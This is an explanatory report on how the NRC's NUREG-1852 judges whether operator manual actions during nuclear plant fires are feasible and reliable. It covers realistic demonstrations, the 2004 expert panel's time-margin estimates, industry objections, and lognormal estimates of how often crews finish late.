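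1. The plant's training simulator shows the first sign of fire. The control-room crew has to notice it, confirm the fire and find out where it is.
2. The crew gets out the fire procedure, calls the brigade, and handles any other emergency procedures that apply.
3. For a reactive action, the simulator also shows the effects of the equipment failure, at the moment that would leave the least time. The crew has to work out what is wrong.
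4. The control room calls in the operators it needs from where they would normally be. If they would have to finish a task before leaving, the exercise should allow for that.
5. The operators receive their instructions, collect their procedures, tools and protective gear, and walk to the equipment by a route that the fire would leave open.
6. They perform the action, or act it out if performing it would endanger the plant.
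7. They check the result and report it to the control room.

Observers time the whole demonstration. The control-room staff also have to carry out their other duties during it, because a supervisor with nothing else to do will answer the radio faster than one who is also directing several teams.

The NRC wants the licensee to choose an established crew at random and to use the minimum number of people allowed on a shift. A hand-picked or larger crew would show only what the plant can do under favorable conditions. The crew should put on and use breathing apparatus if a real fire might require it. The exercise should also show whether operators can read the procedure under emergency lighting, whether there are enough copies, and whether they have somewhere to put it down while they work.

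Staff must not prepare the plant for the test. They should leave tools in their usual places and should not loosen a handwheel that is normally stiff. They also must not choose only from the most recently trained crews. The draft told licensees to consider when a crew was last trained, but the boiling-water reactor owners pointed out that this conflicts with choosing a crew at random. The NRC changed the text to say only that there should be no preparation. It added that a licensee that does not train every crew risks drawing an untrained one.

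One demonstration can cover several actions if their work, time limits, distances and surroundings are similar. The licensee must justify treating the actions as similar.

The Nuclear Energy Institute still considered the requirement an extreme burden. It said a typical plant has 50 to 100 fire shutdown procedures, many of which share the same actions. Plants already trained control-room operators in the simulator and other operators in tasks such as starting a pump by hand, but they did not normally combine the two in one exercise.

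The NRC acknowledged that its demonstration might be more demanding than routine training. It argued that this was justified because the actions would replace physical separation that the law requires. It added that simple actions could rely on ordinary training after the first demonstration. Testing the control room and the valve separately could also leave out the instructions, travel and waiting that take up much of the cooling-water timeline.

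### What an exercise cannot reproduce

Some features of a fire are too dangerous to imitate, and others are too variable for one exercise to cover.

| Feature | What the crew can do in the exercise | What may differ in a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Light and noise | Work under the expected conditions, where safe | Conditions too dangerous to imitate |
| Smoke, toxic gas, heat and radiation | Wear the gear they would need | The conditions themselves |
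| Equipment | Operate it if this does not affect plant safety | Equipment that staff could not operate in the exercise |
| Location of the fire | Follow one or more likely routes | Other routes, hoses in the way, water on the floor |
| People | Use one crew at minimum staffing | Other crews, fear, real time pressure |

The licensee has to add time for whatever the exercise leaves out, but can add less if the exercise is more realistic. For example, if the crew wears breathing apparatus throughout, the licensee doesn't have to guess how much the apparatus would slow them down.

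The boiling-water reactor owners complained that nobody requires such realism, such as stiff handwheels and simulated noise, for other emergency actions. They noted that fire brigades practice with real flames only at separate training sites. The NRC answered that stiff handwheels and noise were examples of possible causes of delay, and that licensees could choose between making the exercise more realistic and allowing more extra time.

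Operators often cannot turn a valve for practice while the plant is running. In that case, the NRC suggests asking several people independently how long turning it would take, but it prefers that licensees time the real operation when the reactor is shut down or the system is out of service.

Operating the equipment can also reveal defects that an operator would miss by only acting out the steps and pointing at switches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Remote Control at Nuclear Power Plants* describes a 1995 example from the Hatch plant in Georgia, involving a panel for controlling equipment from outside the control room. A design error would have prevented one switch from opening its valve, and loose or disconnected wires disabled the controls of two other valves.

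### Repeating the demonstration

Once a simple action has passed its demonstration, regular training and practice may be enough. The NRC wants plants to repeat demonstrations of more complex actions, such as those that involve several people, a strict sequence or different locations. Other examples are actions that require operators to interpret many alarms, deal with an ambiguous situation, or adjust equipment delicately under time pressure.

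Repeat demonstrations keep people in practice and show whether the plant has changed. A new locked door, for example, could slow a route that was quick when the plant first got credit for the action.

Forester and Kolaczkowski suggested classroom training perhaps once a year and a realistic demonstration perhaps once every two years. In NUREG-1852, the NRC tied the frequency to plants' existing training programs rather than setting an interval. It expected all crews to take a turn at the more complex actions eventually.

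If the first demonstration takes longer than the time available, the licensee can change the action and test it again, or use one of the other remedies described earlier. The NRC does not list repeating the demonstration unchanged as a remedy, and a licensee that kept drawing crews until one succeeded would defeat the purpose of choosing at random.

If a later demonstration fails, the plant has to correct the cause. If operators still cannot complete the action in time, the plant should protect the equipment by other means.

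### One crew or every operator

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, opposed adding manual actions to the fire rules. In comments on the NRC's November 2003 draft criteria, it argued that the agency should approve an action only after all of a plant's operators had performed it successfully within a time set by the NRC. It also objected that the draft gave no guidance on the conditions for training and demonstrations, so nobody could measure whether a plant complied. NUREG-1852 later supplied much of this guidance, but the NRC still asked for only one crew to demonstrate an action.

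The NRC thought it might be impractical for every crew to perform the demonstrations within a 12-month training cycle. In its view, one crew's result provides a benchmark, and adding time to that result accounts for slower crews and the shortcomings of the exercise. All crews also receive training.

How well it works to test one crew and add extra time depends on how much the crews differ. Suppose a plant has five crews that would need 22, 23, 24, 26 and 33 minutes for an action, and the time available is 30 minutes. If the licensee tests the 24-minute crew and adds 6 minutes, the action passes, although the slowest crew would be too late. Covering that crew would take at least 9 extra minutes, and more if the extra time must also allow for smoke and stiff valves. The licensee cannot know how much time to add from testing one crew.

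POGO's proposal would expose slow crews and problems that extra time cannot solve, such as a crew that misreads the procedure and never starts the action. Extra time would still be necessary, because people who succeed in a calm exercise may be slower in a fire and may have to work with colleagues from other crews.

The NRC's answer is reasonable for simple actions that every operator practices, because crews will differ mainly in speed. It is weaker for complex actions, in which a crew may misunderstand the situation or lose track of the sequence. The NRC wants every crew to demonstrate complex actions eventually, but a plant can get credit for them after the first crew succeeds.

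## How much extra time is enough

A licensee that times one crew and then adds a margin must decide how large to make it. In 2004, while the NRC was preparing the rule it later withdrew, it asked six experts to recommend a general margin. They said the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The industry objected, and NUREG-1852 sets no fixed margin.

### What the margin has to cover

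The margin has to cover a worse fire than expected, conditions that an exercise may leave out, such as smoke and stiff valves, and errors in the procedure that nobody found because the crew could not operate the equipment during the exercise. It also has to cover differences in people's strength, memory, reaction to a nearby fire and tolerance of a mask, and in how well crews work together. The NRC does not assume that these differences will cause major delays among trained and experienced staff, but it wants licensees to check this for each action.

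The margin must also leave time to correct mistakes. An operator might pull the wrong fuse, discover this when checking the result, and have to go back. The experts thought such errors fairly unlikely. They also expected operators to notice them, because the proposed rule required a reliable sign that each action had worked. But they doubted that licensees would rehearse mistakes in a demonstration, so they wanted the margin to include some time for correcting them, though they did not say how much.

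The margin has to cover only what the licensee has not accounted for elsewhere. By the end of their second meeting, the experts had decided that a licensee should allow for a worse fire when it calculates the time available. It should also build as many difficulties as it reasonably can into the demonstration, for example by having operators start from the farthest place they might plausibly be. The experts' factor of 2 assumes that the licensee has done both.

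### Why the NRC asked experts

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside specialists that advises the NRC, had questioned whether feasible actions would also be reliable. According to the NRC, its staff responded by adding the time margin to the draft criteria. At a meeting in January 2004, staff and contractors agreed to use extra time as a substitute for measuring reliability directly.

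Data on how long the same actions take in exercises and in real fires would have been the best basis for setting the extra time, but the NRC searched a database and found nothing it could use or generalize from. It also considered ANSI/ANS-58.8, an industry standard on response times for operators' safety-related actions. It decided not to use the standard because the relevant data were limited and too broad, the times were probably too conservative for most fire actions, and the technical basis was unclear.

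The NRC found evidence that people underestimate how long actions take. In an extreme case, people expected to need 30 minutes to align, start and control a whole train of a water injection system, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. According to an older NRC handbook on human reliability, actual times could easily be twice the estimates. But this evidence compares estimates with measured times. A licensee that has performed a demonstration already has a measured time, and needs to know how much longer the action would take in a real fire.

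In guidance published in 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute told plants not to dismiss a fire scenario as unimportant if operators had less than an hour to act and would need more than half of the time available. This suggests that the industry, too, was more comfortable when operators had twice as long as they expected to need.

Because it had no data to work from, the NRC relied on the judgment of six experts. Five were its own employees: an inspection team leader, a former senior reactor operator, a specialist in risk assessment, a psychologist, and a former inspector. The sixth was a consultant on fire and flood risk who worked mainly for Sandia National Laboratories. The panel had some experience of running a plant, but none of its members worked at one at the time.

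The experts met on April 1 and 2 and on May 4 and 5, 2004, and considered two examples at each meeting. The planned procedure had four steps:

1. A facilitator described the action and the circumstances.
2. Each expert privately estimated a suitable margin.
3. The group saw all the estimates and discussed the reasons for them.
4. Each expert privately made a final estimate.

The facilitators had planned to combine the final estimates statistically, but afterward decided that the results were too limited. Only the first example has a full set of first and revised estimates, and the experts ran short of time on two of the others. The demonstrations in the examples were also imaginary, although the experts agreed that the times in the first example were reasonable for many plants.

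### Pulling the fuses before the valves open

The first example was the preventive action described earlier, in which an operator pulls fuses so that a fire cannot open the reactor's relief valves. The demonstrated time is 9 minutes, and 20 minutes are available. The NRC recorded how many minutes each expert would add. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Expert | First estimate (minutes added) | Revised estimate (minutes added) | Revised total (minutes) | Within 20 minutes? |
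|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 19 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 19 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 21 | No |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 18 | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 27 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 19 | Yes |

The experts' first estimates ranged from 1 to 30 minutes. After the discussion, four of the six estimates were within a minute of each other. The NRC concluded that the panel was converging on a factor of about 2. Doubling the required time of 9 minutes gives 18, which is less than the 20 minutes available, so the action would count as reliable.

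The table gives weaker support for this conclusion than the NRC's summary suggests. Doubling adds 9 minutes, which is the smallest of the six revised estimates. With the margins experts 3 and 5 wanted, the totals would be 21 and 27 minutes, and the plant would get no credit for the action. The revised totals average 20.5 minutes, which is also over the limit, although expert 5's estimate raises the average considerably and the median is 19. An expert who adds 18 minutes thinks a plant should have 27 minutes available before it relies on its crews, not that most crews will need that long.

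The experts' agreement is also hard to interpret. According to the NRC, the discussion showed some experts that they had overlooked legitimate causes of delay, and others that they had included things that did not belong. Those are good reasons to change an estimate, but people also tend to move toward the rest of a group. In 2007 the NRC warned that a panel seeking consensus can lose minority views and that a dominant member can have too much influence. Expert 1 went from 23 minutes to 10 and expert 6 from 1 minute to 10, and neither had seen new data.

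### Pulling the fuses after the valves open

In the second example, the crew waits for signs that the relief valves have opened and then sends someone to pull the fuses. The demonstrated time is 4.5 minutes, counted from when the valves open. Three experts would have added 7.5 minutes, and the others 8.5, 13 and 25. Doubling the demonstrated time adds 4.5 minutes, which is less than any of the experts would have added.

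Expert 1, who added 13 minutes, had also allowed for delays in finding the fire. The NRC therefore compared that figure with the 11.5 minutes from first detection to the end of the action, which gives a factor of 2.1. For the other five experts, the factors ranged from 2.7 to 6.6.

These estimates are less dependable than the first set. The experts made them in a hurry at the end of the second day and had no chance to revise them. They also disagreed about whether to count the earlier work of finding the fire. The NRC concluded only that reactive actions might need a larger margin than preventive ones. This is plausible, since in a reactive action the crew must also recognize what has gone wrong.

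### Switching cooling-water trains

At the second meeting, the experts considered the cooling-water example, in which two operators and the control room switch from one train to the other in 24 minutes. This time they estimated how long each step would take in a fire. The NRC gives these results, in minutes:

| Step | Demonstrated | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
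|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the fire | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Instruct the operators | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Travel and call in | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Switch trains | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5. Pull three breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6. Close the connecting valve | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 7. Open the pump breaker | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
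| 8. Final check | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total as printed | 24 | 35 | 30 | 34 | 46 | 33 | 28 |

None of the experts added time for finding the fire. They disagreed most about the connecting valve, which is in a room where water from nearby sprinklers might reach the floor. Expert 4 allowed 14 minutes for this step instead of the demonstrated 4, and those 10 extra minutes were almost half of the 22 that Expert 4 added in total.

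Expert 5's steps add up to 35 minutes, so either the total or one of the steps is wrong. The error makes little difference to the result. The NRC's summary is less accurate, putting the smallest increase at a factor of 1.25, the largest at about 2 and the average at about 1.5. In the table, the factors range from 1.17 to 1.92 and average 1.43, or 1.44 if expert 5's total is 35. Every expert's total is below the 48 minutes that doubling would give.

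After discussing these results, many of the experts thought a factor of 1.5 to 2 might be reasonable. But they remembered that some of them had wanted considerably more in the earlier examples.

The fourth example was the variant in which the fire closes three valves before the operators can cut their power, which makes the demonstrated time 32 minutes. Here the experts left out variation in the fire because they had decided it belonged in the calculation of the time available. For each step, the facilitators recorded the range of additions the experts proposed after discussion.

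| Cause of delay | Minutes added |
|---|---|
| Conditions missing from the demonstration | 6.2 to 14.5 |
| Differences between people and crews | 5 to 13 |
| Both | 11.2 to 27.5 |

Reopening the three valves accounted for 4 to 9 of these minutes. The NRC calls the overall increase "roughly" 50 to 100 percent, but 11.2 minutes is 35 percent of 32 minutes, and 27.5 minutes is 86 percent. The range is probably wider than the spread between individual experts, because its ends are the sums of the lowest and highest figures for each step. Even the highest total, 59.5 minutes, is less than the 64 minutes that doubling would give.

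In both cooling-water examples, the NRC's rounding made the increases look larger and closer to doubling. This error does little harm in itself, because a margin that is too large is safer than one that is too small. But a reader who relied on the summaries would think the examples supported a factor of 2 more consistently than they did.

### From four examples to one factor

The panel concluded that a factor of at least 2 would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure." It based this on the examples, its review of possible causes of delay, and the need for time to correct mistakes. The last reason matters most for the cooling-water examples, where the estimated delays alone did not justify doubling the time.

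The experts considered different margins for different kinds of action but decided that simple and complex actions could share one, because both would have to meet the same criteria and a multiplier automatically gives longer tasks more time. They also saw no need for a separate margin for later actions, since they expected nearly all operator manual actions to matter only in the first hour.

However, the median addition in the first three examples was almost the same number of minutes, even though the actions differed greatly in length.

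| Example | Demonstrated time | Median addition | Factor this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses, before the valves open | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.1 |
| Fuses, after the valves open | 4.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.8 |
| Switching cooling-water trains | 24 minutes | About 10 minutes | 1.4 |

This makes sense if many delays do not depend on the length of the task. A locked door or a faulty radio might delay an operator by several minutes, whether the task is to pull one fuse or to spend half an hour realigning a system. Longer tasks leave more chances for delay, and the experts added more than 10 minutes in the fourth example. But a fixed factor of 2 seems too small for very short actions and perhaps generous for long ones. Three examples from one panel are too few to be sure, especially as the experts rushed the second.

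The NRC saw part of this problem. Instructions from the NRC to its staff called for the proposed rule to offer a range of options for the margin and to invite comments, without recommending one. The draft guide that the NRC issued with the rule in February 2005 used the factor of 2 throughout. For example, an action that takes 15 minutes would need 30 minutes available. But the guide also suggested some alternatives:

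- a factor between 2 and 4, depending on the circumstances
- different factors for different actions, such as one for a single operator and another for a sequence involving several people
- a minimum addition, such as 10 minutes, for actions so short that doubling would add less than 5

The minimum addition fits the panel's estimates best. In the second example, adding 10 minutes would have satisfied four of the six experts, while doubling the time would have satisfied none.

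### The industry's objections

When the NRC withdrew the proposed rule in 2006, it reported that four utilities, a group representing nuclear utilities, and the Nuclear Energy Institute had objected to the time margin in their comments. Their main complaints were that the factor of 2 was arbitrary, unprecedented and inconsistent with other plant programs, such as emergency operating procedures, and that the calculations of the time available were already conservative enough to provide a margin.

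The factor was somewhat arbitrary. The experts' estimates implied factors from below 1.2 to above 6, and nobody had data to show which were right. But any general figure would have had the same weakness, and setting no margin would also have been a judgment, and a less cautious one. The industry's claim that the factor was unprecedented is less convincing, because its own guidance had singled out actions that needed more than half of the available time. However, the guidance used that threshold to decide which scenarios deserved more study, while the proposed rule would have used it to decide which actions a plant could rely on.

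The complaint about conservatism is stronger. Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes, and the licensee calculates that 20 are available by assuming that the fire destroys everything in the room at once. Doubling the time needed gives 24 minutes, so the action fails the test. If a more realistic calculation would show that 30 minutes are available, the crew has 18 to spare. The licensee has to provide a full margin on top of a calculation that already allows for a bad fire.

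The industry made the same argument about the draft of NUREG-1852, which no longer required a fixed factor. The owners of boiling-water reactors called the need for a manual action an "analytical artifact" of conservative assumptions about how a fire starts, spreads and damages circuits. They thought that further theoretical requirements made the criteria very difficult to apply, and that the small reduction in risk did not justify the effort.

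The NRC replied that the uncertainties "genuinely exist." It said the criteria have to cover every action a plant may need because the fire rules do not rank actions by their importance to risk. It added that licensees who found this too difficult could install the protection the rules prescribe or adopt the alternative fire standard that takes risk into account. The reply answers the suggestion that the delays are imaginary, but it does not show that a conservative calculation fails to allow for them. The NRC had already given way on that point, because the draft allowed licensees to argue that such a calculation does allow for them.

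The Tennessee Valley Authority raised a different objection, that a plant with automatic detection and suppression throughout and a professional fire department should get some credit for them. Fire protection has three layers: preventing fires, detecting and extinguishing them, and shutting down safely. The rules let strength in one layer partly compensate for weakness in another, but the time margin concerned only safe shutdown.

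The NRC answered that manual actions are typically less reliable than the barriers they replace, so licensees must show that the actions are feasible and reliable. It also said that NUREG-1852 was not the place to weigh all the layers together. Both positions have some merit. Firefighters who put a fire out quickly may save an operator from having to act, and may keep smoke off the route, but they can't make up for a stiff valve, a slow crew or a missing ladder.

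### What NUREG-1852 settled on

NUREG-1852 still requires licensees to show that enough extra time is available, but leaves the amount to them. The NRC kept the panel's work in an appendix to illustrate how to think about delays. The NRC states that licensees do not always have to show a factor of 2 or use a panel.

A licensee can estimate the time required in two ways. It can add time to the demonstrated time for each possible delay, or it can make a deliberately high estimate and explain why this covers the possible delays.

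How much extra time a licensee must add depends on the uncertainties it has already allowed for. In one example from the NRC, a licensee calculates the time available realistically and holds its demonstration under fairly ideal conditions, so it must add time for every uncertainty and justify the amount. In another, a licensee calculates the time available very conservatively and holds a demonstration that nearly duplicates a real fire. This licensee may have to add little or no time if it can show that the calculation and demonstration cover the uncertainties. The NRC says it provided this flexibility because the industry had objected to a single margin.

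The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the draft restated the withdrawn rule in a document of lower standing. The NRC replied that the criteria remained valid without the rule, and that licensees could now choose how to meet them.

The advisory committee reviewed the final draft of NUREG-1852 in June 2007. Junge (2007), one of the committee's staff engineers, reports in the memo *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on the Final Draft NUREG-1852* that the committee agreed that manual actions should be feasible and reliable. It wanted the document to explain its intended use, mention methods from risk assessment and human reliability analysis, and describe the skills needed on a panel that sets a margin, but it did not ask the NRC to restore a fixed factor. The NRC staff made changes along these lines and also stated that complex actions need more rigorous analysis than simple ones.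 Junge considered the response satisfactory.

The NRC now says that a panel should generally cover several disciplines, which could include human reliability analysis, fire protection, operations, instrumentation, training and procedure writing, depending on the fire. The panel may also need a radiation specialist if radiation is a concern. The NRC says panel members are typically independent. It also says that operators can be too optimistic about how quickly they can act, and that a panel has to control for this.

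The main advantage of the compromise is that it rewards better evidence. Under a fixed factor, a licensee that ran its demonstration in smoke-free corridors with loose valves would have had to show the same percentage of extra time as one that made its crew wear breathing apparatus and turn stiff handwheels. The realistic exercise would take longer, so the more careful licensee would have needed more time in total. Under NUREG-1852, that licensee can ask for a smaller margin because its demonstration was more realistic.

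The compromise also allows actions that a fixed factor would have ruled out, perhaps needlessly. In the lower cable spreading room at Wolf Creek, detection, diagnosis and the actions take 29 minutes, and 50 are available. Doubling would require 58 minutes, so the plant could not credit the actions. Wolf Creek instead adds 13 minutes for uncertainty, or 45 percent, which leaves 8 minutes to spare. It can reasonably argue for the smaller figure because it assumes that the equipment fails when the fire starts and that the operator performs the two actions in the less favorable order. The 45 percent is also close to the panel's average for switching the cooling-water trains, an action of similar length.

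The drawback of this flexibility is that there is no longer a common minimum for extra time. The NRC says that NUREG-1852 makes staff reviews consistent by giving reviewers one coherent set of criteria. The criteria do ensure that every reviewer considers the same causes of delay, but two reviewers could still disagree about how many minutes to allow for each. Reviewers have no more data than the panel had in 2004, when six people who had heard the same description gave first estimates ranging from 1 to 30 minutes.

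The licensee also has a greater interest in the answer than the NRC's panel had, because it may have to build a fire barrier if the required margin is too large. Suppose the crew in the first example had 15 minutes to pull the fuses instead of 20. The crew needs 9, so 6 would be left. The action would not meet a factor of 2, and each of the six experts wanted at least 9 extra minutes in the end. Under NUREG-1852, a licensee could argue that 6 minutes are enough, perhaps with the support of its own panel. The NRC's reviewer would have to find the weakness in that argument without a minimum figure to compare the 6 minutes with.

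## What the margin implies about the chance of failure

The experts who recommended doubling the demonstrated time said this would give high confidence of a low probability of failure. The NRC gives 95 percent confidence of a 1 percent failure probability as an example of what that could mean, but adds that specific numerical goals did not seem practical. The experts therefore chose their factor without calculating the failure rate it would produce. That rate can be calculated, but the result depends on how much crews differ in speed.

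### From minutes to a probability

Few crews finish a task much faster than usual, but a crew that runs into trouble can take several times as long. A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape, and the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, an overview of the NRC's current tools for estimating human error, reports that it generally fits operators' measured response times better than other distributions do. If it holds, the chance that a crew finishes too late is:

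1 − Φ[ln(time available / median time) / σ]

Half of all crews finish within the median time. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the crews' times, so it measures how widely those times spread. Φ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes and 20 are available. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 2, is 0.69. Dividing this by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of crew times, gives the margin in standard deviations. If σ is 0.28, the margin is 2.48, and a normal distribution implies that about 0.7 percent of crews, or roughly one in 150, would be late. If σ is 0.5, about 8 percent would be late, or one in 12. Allowing twice the median time keeps late crews to 1 percent only if σ is no more than 0.30.

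With σ at 0.28, about two-thirds of crews take between 7.6 and 13.2 minutes, and with σ at 0.5, between 6.1 and 16.5 minutes. A plant that timed three or four crews could easily mistake one spread for the other, although twelve times as many crews are late with the larger one.

Shalabi's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a version of the formula for fires. It subtracts the time for the manual work from the time available, and compares the remainder with the median time the crew needs to respond. The difference is large in the panel's second example, where the crew needs 1.5 minutes to notice the open relief valves and call an operator, and 3 minutes for the work. If the formula covers the whole 4.5 minutes, with 9 minutes available and σ at 0.5, it gives an 8 percent chance of being late. If the 3 minutes of work are fixed, 6 minutes remain for a median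 response time of 1.5 minutes, and the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Treating the work as fixed is reasonable for a switch in the control room, but doubtful for an operator who has to cross the plant during a fire.

### The crew that happens to be tested

A licensee does not know the median time because it times only one crew, which may be faster or slower than most. The comparison is then between two crews drawn at random, one in the exercise and one on duty during the fire. The standard deviation of the difference between their log times is σ√2. With σ at 0.28, the chance that the crew on duty takes more than twice as long as the exercise crew is about 4 percent, six times the earlier figure.

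This 4 percent is an average over all the crews the licensee might draw. If the median time is 10 minutes, one crew in 20 would finish in 6.3 minutes or less. A licensee that drew a crew taking 6.3 minutes would consider 12.6 minutes enough, but 20 percent of crews would need longer. The licensee could not detect the problem from the exercise, because a fast time looks like a good result.

In its example, the NRC also asks for 95 percent confidence. With σ at 0.28, doubling the demonstrated time would give 99 percent of crews enough time in only about 56 percent of demonstrations. Raising that 56 percent to 95 percent would require multiplying the demonstrated time by about 3, or by more than 7 if σ is 0.5. Doubling would be enough only if σ were below about 0.17.

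This test is harsher than the panel's assumptions, because the panel expected licensees to build difficulties into the exercise. If those difficulties make the exercise 20 percent slower than a typical real performance, the chance of failure falls from 4 percent to 1.4 percent. But if a real fire slows crews by 20 percent compared with the exercise, the chance rises to about 10 percent. The realism of the exercise therefore matters about as much as the choice of factor.

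### How widely measured times spread

Chang summarizes two analyses of operators' response times from experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, and the Halden laboratory in Norway. In EPRI's data, the 95th-percentile response time can be up to six times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.09. Preliminary results show the widest spreads for short control-room actions, such as those under 20 minutes. For long actions, Chang considers twice the median a reasonable bound, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.42.

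The table applies the formula to these values and to the assumed ones above.

| σ | Late at twice the median | Late at twice one random crew's time | Multiple of the median that leaves 1% late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (assumed) | 0.7% | 4% | 1.9 |
| 0.42 (bound for long actions) | 5% | 12% | 2.7 |
| 0.50 (assumed) | 8% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 1.09 (widest in EPRI's data) | 26% | 33% | 13 |

By these figures, doubling would not reliably reach the 1 percent level even for long actions, and for some short ones it would leave a quarter of crews late. The true position may be better, because the last row is an extreme and the data include crews that made and then corrected a mistake, such as opening the wrong procedure. But Chang says there is little data on tasks outside the control room, such as operator manual actions. The time taken to walk to a valve may vary less than the time taken to diagnose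 a fault, or more if there is smoke on the stairs.

The measurements support the pattern in the panel's estimates, in which short actions needed proportionally more extra time than long ones. This strengthens the case for adding a minimum number of minutes, one of the alternatives in the NRC's 2005 draft guide.

Part of the reason may be that a long action consists of many steps, and a quick step can offset a slow one. Suppose each of the eight steps in the cooling-water example has a σ of 0.5. If the delays are unrelated, the σ of the total is only about 0.2. But if a crew that is slow at one step is slow at all of them, perhaps because its members are frightened or wearing masks, the σ of the total is about 0.5. Suh and Park (2020) also add lognormal times in a model of delayed actions during severe accidents.

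The time available is uncertain too. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues, in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), warn that single figures for the two times can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. They recommend comparing the full distributions. For example, if the median time available is twice the median time required and σ is 0.28 for the crews, the share of crews that finish late rises from 0.7 percent when the time available is fixed to 2.2 percent when it varies with a σ of 0.2. A licensee can avoid this increase by using a low enough figure for the time available, such as the NRC's bounding estimate. Chang recommends fixed values for now, because there is little information about how the time available varies.

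The NRC has consulted experts again. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop at which six specialists discussed how to estimate the time available and the time required. Unlike the 2004 panel, the specialists gave advice on methods but no numerical estimates.

### What a successful demonstration proves

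A licensee could avoid assumptions about σ by counting successes, but this would take far more trials than any plant is likely to run. One success in one trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5 percent, because a lower rate would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time.

| Successes in a row | Success rate they support with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
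| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Each figure in the second column is the success rate at which that many successes in a row would occur 5 percent of the time. For 59 trials the rate is about 95 percent, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, showing a 95 percent success rate takes 93 trials instead of 59.

A plant with five crews, each demonstrating an action once every two years, would need about 24 years to collect 59 trials and 120 years to collect 299. Even then, the trials would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials, because the same few crews would be repeating the action and learning from practice.

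Recorded times give more information than a count of passes. Suppose 48 minutes are available to the five crews imagined earlier, which need 22, 23, 24, 26 and 33 minutes. If we count only the five passes, the results support a success rate of only 55 percent. But the times have a σ of about 0.16 and are all far below the limit. If they are lognormal, they support a success rate of more than 90 percent with the same confidence. This rate is higher because it takes into account how early each crew finished. A crew that finishes in 24 minutes and one that finishes in 47 both pass, but the second result suggests that other crews could run out of time.

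The statistical gain depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Five ordinary performances cannot show how often a crew finds a door locked or misreads the procedure, and a lognormal curve fitted to five times may underestimate such events. A single time gives no measure of spread, so a licensee that has timed one crew has to take σ from somewhere else or rely on judgment, as the panel did. A plant whose crews take turns at the demonstration could estimate its own σ with little extra work by recording each crew's time.

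### Being late and being wrong

The time-reliability curve covers only crews that take the right action too late. A crew can also take the wrong action, or never notice that it has to act, with plenty of time left. Human reliability analysis usually estimates the two kinds of failure separately. In IDHEAS-ECA, a method the NRC published in 2022, the total probability of failure is:

1 − (1 − probability of a wrong response) × (1 − probability of being late)

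The probability of being late assumes that the crew works at a normal pace without complications, and the probability of a wrong response assumes that the crew has enough time. If 0.7 percent of crews would be late and 1 percent would respond incorrectly, the total is 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.28, doubling the available time again would nearly eliminate lateness, but the total would still be about 1 percent. After that, better instruments, procedures or training would help more than extra time.

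To estimate the probability of a wrong response, analysts divide the action into critical tasks. For each task, they consider whether operators could fail to notice something, understand it, decide what to do, act, or coordinate with another team. The starting error rates depend on how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. Other conditions, such as stress and poor procedures, then raise the rates. These effects add rather than multiply, so two conditions that would each triple the error rate raise it fivefold together.

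The two kinds of failure are partly linked. IDHEAS-ECA counts time pressure as a cause of wrong responses, so a small margin can increase both probabilities. A large margin can help a crew to correct a mistake, which was one of the panel's reasons for doubling the time. But IDHEAS-ECA allows credit for this only if the crew can still reverse the mistake, some sign reveals it, someone is responsible for watching for that sign, and the sign appears early enough. Extra time meets only part of the last condition. The NRC warns analysts that the basic error rates already reflect some checking by the operators and their colleagues, so further credit for correcting mistakes could count the same checks twice.

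Measured times raise a similar problem. IDHEAS-ECA defines the time required as the time a crew needs when it makes no such errors, but the data Chang describes also include times from crews that made them. An analyst who takes σ from these data and then adds a separate probability of error may count some failures twice.

Chang describes a failure that timing would not explain. Fourteen crews trained on a simulated loss of a component cooling water pump, the kind of pump in the NRC's cooling-water example. No alarms were lit on the panel beforehand, and no known condition made the new alarm hard to see, but one crew did not notice that the pump had stopped. The evaluators blamed "poor practices" and a lack of a questioning attitude. One failure in 14 is 7 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 30 percent. According to Chang, crews in this database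 missed signals mostly when they had to notice them without a procedure to direct them. This supports the NRC's advice that fire procedures include reminders for signals that have no alarm.

For fires, the main US guidance is NUREG-1921, which the NRC (2012) published jointly with EPRI. A summary paper on the project, *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2011), describes three levels of increasing detail: screening, scoping and detailed analysis. For detailed analysis, analysts can use either of two EPRI methods, one based on the causes of errors and the other on the time-reliability curve, or the NRC's ATHEANA method.

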